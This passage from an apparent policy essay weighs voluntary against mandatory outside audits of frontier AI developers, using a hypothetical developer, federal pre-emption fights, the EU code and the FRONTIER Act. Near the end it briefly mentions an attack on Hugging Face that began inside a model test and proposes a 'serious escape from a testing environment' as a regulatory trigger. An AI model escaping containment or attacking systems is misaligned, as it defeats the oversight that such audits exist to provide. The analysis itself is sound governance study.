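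The threat of a law is weaker when it applies to a whole industry. If Developer B's membership would only lower the chance of a law from 60% to 50%, joining would save it $4 million, and it would do better to let its rivals join and hope legislators were satisfied. In 2008 Segerson and Na Li Dawson showed that an agreement with an industry-wide target can hold despite this problem, but some companies would free-ride on the others' work. A legislature can avoid the problem by threatening only the companies that stay out, so that each company's decision determines whether it faces the rule.

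### From persuasion to punishment

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, deals with how a regulator should use its powers once it has them. It describes a pyramid of responses, with persuasion at the base. The regulator moves up only when a company refuses to cooperate, first to a warning, then to a civil penalty, then to a criminal penalty, and finally to revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company reforms. Most companies should stay at the base because they know that harsher penalties follow.

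A voluntary certificate could serve as the base of such a pyramid. SB 813 has nothing above the base for developers, so if Developer B declines California's invitation to hire an auditor, the state can do nothing under that act. A pyramid with no middle has a similar weakness, because companies know that officials who can only send a letter or shut a company down will usually send a letter.

Ayres and Braithwaite also favoured "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. California's SB 53 is similar in that it penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks, but the state doesn't approve the frameworks first.

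### How federal pre-emption weakens a state's threat

Congress can undermine a state's threat through pre-emption, which means passing a federal law that overrides state laws. Even the prospect of such a law can weaken a voluntary scheme. Suppose Developer B sees a 60% chance that California will pass the $40 million rule. Its expected cost is $24 million, so it joins a scheme that would prevent the rule. If it then learns that there is a 50% chance Congress will override California, its expected cost falls to $12 million and it stays out.

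That prospect has changed several times. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and denying some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

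Federal officials can also pressure a state directly. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason, but the bill's failure would have given developers watching Utah less reason to join a voluntary program.

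The main pre-emption proposal now is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. The bill contains its own duties in those areas, so developers would face federal rules instead of the threat of state ones. Pre-emption without any federal duties would be much worse for a voluntary scheme, because developers would have nothing left to avoid by joining.

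In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Ted Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, also wants federal standards to be a minimum for the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

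The states' threat is therefore more credible than it was when Utah's bill failed, and Newsom's executive order has already produced recommendations for compulsory testing in California. A federal mandate is harder to predict. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for compulsory rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain. The Democrats' new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

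### What would move Developer B

A legislature that doesn't want to rely on threats can attach an immediate cost to staying out. The table lists six ways to do it, roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful. The first, second and fourth keep the safe harbour, so Developer B joins if staying out costs it more than $16.8 million a year. The other three need no legal reward. Without one, the extra care and the audit would leave Developer B $24 million a year worse off, so staying out would have to cost it more than that.

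| Design | What would move Developer B | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publish who declined | Losing more than $16.8m a year in profit as customers leave | Few customers care about harm to strangers |
| Buy only certified systems | Government contracts that earn it more than $16.8m a year | Developers that don't sell to governments |
| Compulsory insurance | More than $4bn of cover, priced according to its care | Insurers may not sell it |
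| Stricter liability for the uncertified | Nothing, if disasters are its only liability | Companies that can't pay |
| Free choice of certifier, but no option to have none | An expected penalty above $24m a year, and a strict minimum standard | Lax certifiers |
| Licensing | Losing a business that earns more than $24m a year | Models already available for download |

If Developer B keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, publishing its name would have to reduce its sales by $84 million. A loss that large is plausible for a company with a famous chatbot and nervous business customers, but unlikely for one that few people have heard of.

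A purchasing rule has the same effect if governments buy $84 million a year from Developer B and would stop if it had no certificate. The rule also has a legal advantage, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would still let states decide which AI systems they buy. California could therefore require certificates from its own suppliers even if Congress barred it from requiring audits of everyone else.

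Compulsory insurance makes Developer B pay for damage beyond its own assets. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium would be $100 million a year at Developer B's current 1% risk of disaster, but only $40 million if extra care cut that risk to 0.4%. The $60 million saving is well above the $24 million cost of the extra care and audit. But the insurer must be able to tell whether Developer B is careful. If it charges everyone the same, Developer B saves nothing by taking more care and carries on as before. A reliable certificate would help the insurer identify careful developers, so insurance and certification work better together than separately.

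Insurance is hard to find because many insurers are excluding AI from their policies. A law requiring cover that nobody sold would amount to a ban. American nuclear law avoids this problem by combining private insurance with a shared pool, to which every operator contributes after a serious accident at any plant. A similar pool for AI would give careful developers a financial reason to complain about careless ones.

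Stricter liability is probably the most natural penalty, because the scheme already uses protection from liability as its reward, but it would not bring in Developer B. Uncertified developers might have to pay for all the harm they caused, even if they weren't careless. In the original example, Developer B stays out even though a disaster would cost it everything it owns. Removing the need to prove fault, or doubling the damages, can't take more than that.

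In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts could get round this by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that revealed a risk of a much larger, uninsurable one. Suppose Developer B has a 10% chance each year of such an accident and would owe $300 million in punitive damages for it if uncertified. Developer B could pay that sum, so staying out would have an expected cost of $30 million a year, and it would join to avoid that. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, so courts might cut such an award drastically after a minor accident.

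Requiring every developer to choose a certifier, as Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023, easily brings Developer B into the scheme but may not make it any safer. If one certifier asks for nothing beyond its $2 million fee, Developer B will hire that one. Even a modest penalty for having no certifier would then get every developer to join without taking any extra care. The government therefore has to set a minimum standard and check that certifiers apply it.

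Under licensing, nobody may release a frontier model without official permission. If Developer B's models earn more than $24 million a year, it will take the extra care. If they earn less, it will close, which also removes the danger. Licensing is the surest way to change Developer B's behaviour, but it makes the government's mistakes more harmful, because a wrong refusal keeps a useful product from everyone.

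### Europe's optional code and compulsory law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computation, the company must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the duties.

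Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

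Meta is still bound by every duty in the Act that applied before it refused to sign the code, and it has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The Commission said it would judge signatories mainly by whether they followed the code, and might take their commitments into account when setting fines. It said companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. A Californian developer that declines an audit under SB 813 faces no such demands.

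Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Developer B's turnover were below €500 million, the largest fine would be €15 million, less than it would spend on extra care in a year. But the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. That would deter a company with many European customers much more than the fine would.

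Many companies signed the European code partly because they were going to be regulated either way, and it set out how to comply. Some would probably have signed a purely voluntary document too, as they did in Washington and Seoul. The better argument for the European design is that it depends much less on who signs.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have qualified outsiders audit them every year from 2028. In our example, hiring an auditor costs Developer B only $2 million, so a fairly small expected penalty would persuade it to hire one. Persuading it to spend another $40 million on the auditor's recommendations would take a much larger expected penalty.

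The federal proposals began with the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Under the draft, large frontier developers "would have to retain" federally licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation. The draft appeared days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026).

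The draft would also have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. LawAI, a research institute, reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption before he persuaded Trahan. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the pre-emption.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July, and Congress has not passed it. The Act divides developers into three tiers based on their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

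| Developer | How it qualifies | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending | A licensed IVO also reports, at least every six months, on whether its precautions are adequate |

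*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. Developer B, with $3 billion in assets, would most likely be in the middle tier. Its auditor would check whether it had followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and Developer B's safety would depend heavily on how strict those requirements were. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from requiring a more thorough audit.

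A developer that refused its audit could be fined up to $1 million for each day of delay, or $365 million over a year. Developer B would comply even if it thought it had only a 7% chance of having to pay that much. The fine would deter Anthropic less, because its revenue is about $180 million a day. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to order a company to comply, so a rich developer couldn't simply pay the fine and keep refusing the audit.

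The bill has some good safeguards against lenient certifiers. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. Officials could also order a fresh assessment to check the findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But very large developers would still choose their own IVO.

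The bill's pyramid has a gap in the middle. After an unfavourable report, the developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO then says whether that is enough. But the bill does not list ignoring the IVO's recommendations as a violation, so a developer could publish the criticism and carry on as before unless its own framework required it to act.

The next step up is an order from the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Officials would probably use this power rarely, so most criticism from an IVO would put pressure on developers only through publicity.

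Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it fits that incident better.

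### Who wants binding rules

Anthropic argued in 2024 that outside testing should eventually be required by law, but that companies, governments and researchers needed to try it first because nobody yet knew what the standards should be. By June 2026 it thought it was time for that requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an essay in which Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He wants qualified outsiders to test them for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. In September OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

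These companies may be sincerely worried, but they also have a commercial reason to support such rules. A developer that already pays for outside testing gains when its rivals have to pay for it too. A developer might also prefer a single federal law to none if that law displaced stricter state ones.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that counts OpenAI among its members, opposed even SB 813's optional audits. It feared that if the bill told courts to consider audits and gave undefined standards weight in lawsuits, companies would buy audits defensively, and audits could become a "de facto expectation". The group supports compulsory risk management and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, carried out by the companies themselves.

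The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, wants one national standard. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

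### The case against compulsion

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. The FRONTIER Act would ask an IVO whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but there is no agreed way to estimate either. A model that might cure diseases could pass despite a considerable risk of disaster, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. A voluntary scheme has the same problem, but making a bad standard compulsory would force every developer, not just those that chose to adopt it, to spend money on the wrong precautions.

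This is a good reason to start with the narrower questions auditors can already answer, but a weaker reason to let Developer B avoid those questions too.

There may also be too few auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the government licensed the first one able to take a client. If only one or two had a licence by then, five very large developers would be competing for their time. The IVOs could rush their work, or officials could lower the licensing standards for new ones. Kalkar and colleagues warn that compulsory verification without well-designed institutions is vulnerable to capture, in which the industry controls the people meant to check it.

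Compulsory audits can protect large companies from competition. A $2 million audit costs Anthropic about 16 minutes of revenue, but it would take 4% of the total assets of a start-up with $50 million. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by exempting smaller companies from audits, but it lets officials only raise the thresholds, not lower them. Today's most dangerous capabilities will be much cheaper to build in a year or so, so a growing share of the developers that have them could be exempt.

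Rules are also slow to take effect. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one is licensed. A laboratory that releases a model every two months could release nine in that time. After that, IVOs could propose and update their own methods, which is meant to help the rules keep pace, so the delay would be worst at the start.

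Finally, a national law has little power over developers abroad. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, governing open-source models or reporting incidents. If strict rules drove customers to developers in countries without such arrangements, the danger might move abroad rather than shrink. But a voluntary scheme can't reach those developers either, so this is a stronger argument for international agreements than for leaving domestic developers alone.

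### A voluntary trial with an end date

Anthropic's 2024 argument suggests a compromise in which willing developers test the audits first, while mistakes still do little harm. Certifiers would gain experience and hire staff, and officials would learn which checks found real problems. The legislature could then require the checks that worked. This deals with the shortage of auditors and the weakness of their methods much better than imposing a full set of rules at once.

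The trial would teach officials less about reluctant companies. Volunteers have little reason to hide documents from an auditor they invited, so a method that works on them might fail on Developer B. The state should therefore rehearse unannounced checks and disputes over access during the voluntary stage, even if the volunteers don't seem to need them.

The larger danger is that the trial never ends. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The Commission had threatened to propose a law if they fell short. In 2008 new cars in the EU still averaged about 154 grams, and because the promise was collective, no single company was responsible for breaking it. The EU then carried out the threat, over a decade after the promise, by passing binding limits with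 fines for individual manufacturers. The official average fell below 120 grams by 2015, though cars emitted considerably more on the road than in the official tests.

An AI statute could avoid that delay by setting the date in advance. For example, it could make audits voluntary until 2029 and compulsory afterwards, unless the legislature votes to extend the trial. Companies that wanted to keep the scheme voluntary would then have to get an extension passed, whereas under an ordinary voluntary law they only have to stop a mandate from passing. Developer B would also have a reason to join early, because it would soon have to take the extra care anyway and could influence the standard in the meantime.

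The statute could bring the date forward if, for example, there was a serious escape from a testing environment or any developer above a given size refused to take part. Such triggers should depend on facts that somebody outside the companies can establish. Any safe harbour should expire on the same date. Otherwise, the developers that benefit from it will have a strong reason to defend the voluntary scheme.

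SB 813 contains no date or trigger of this kind, so making its audits mandatory would take a new law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, California could keep its voluntary scheme but could no longer make it compulsory for catastrophic risks. Trahan's revised version would still let California do so if the state's audits protected people better than the federal ones.
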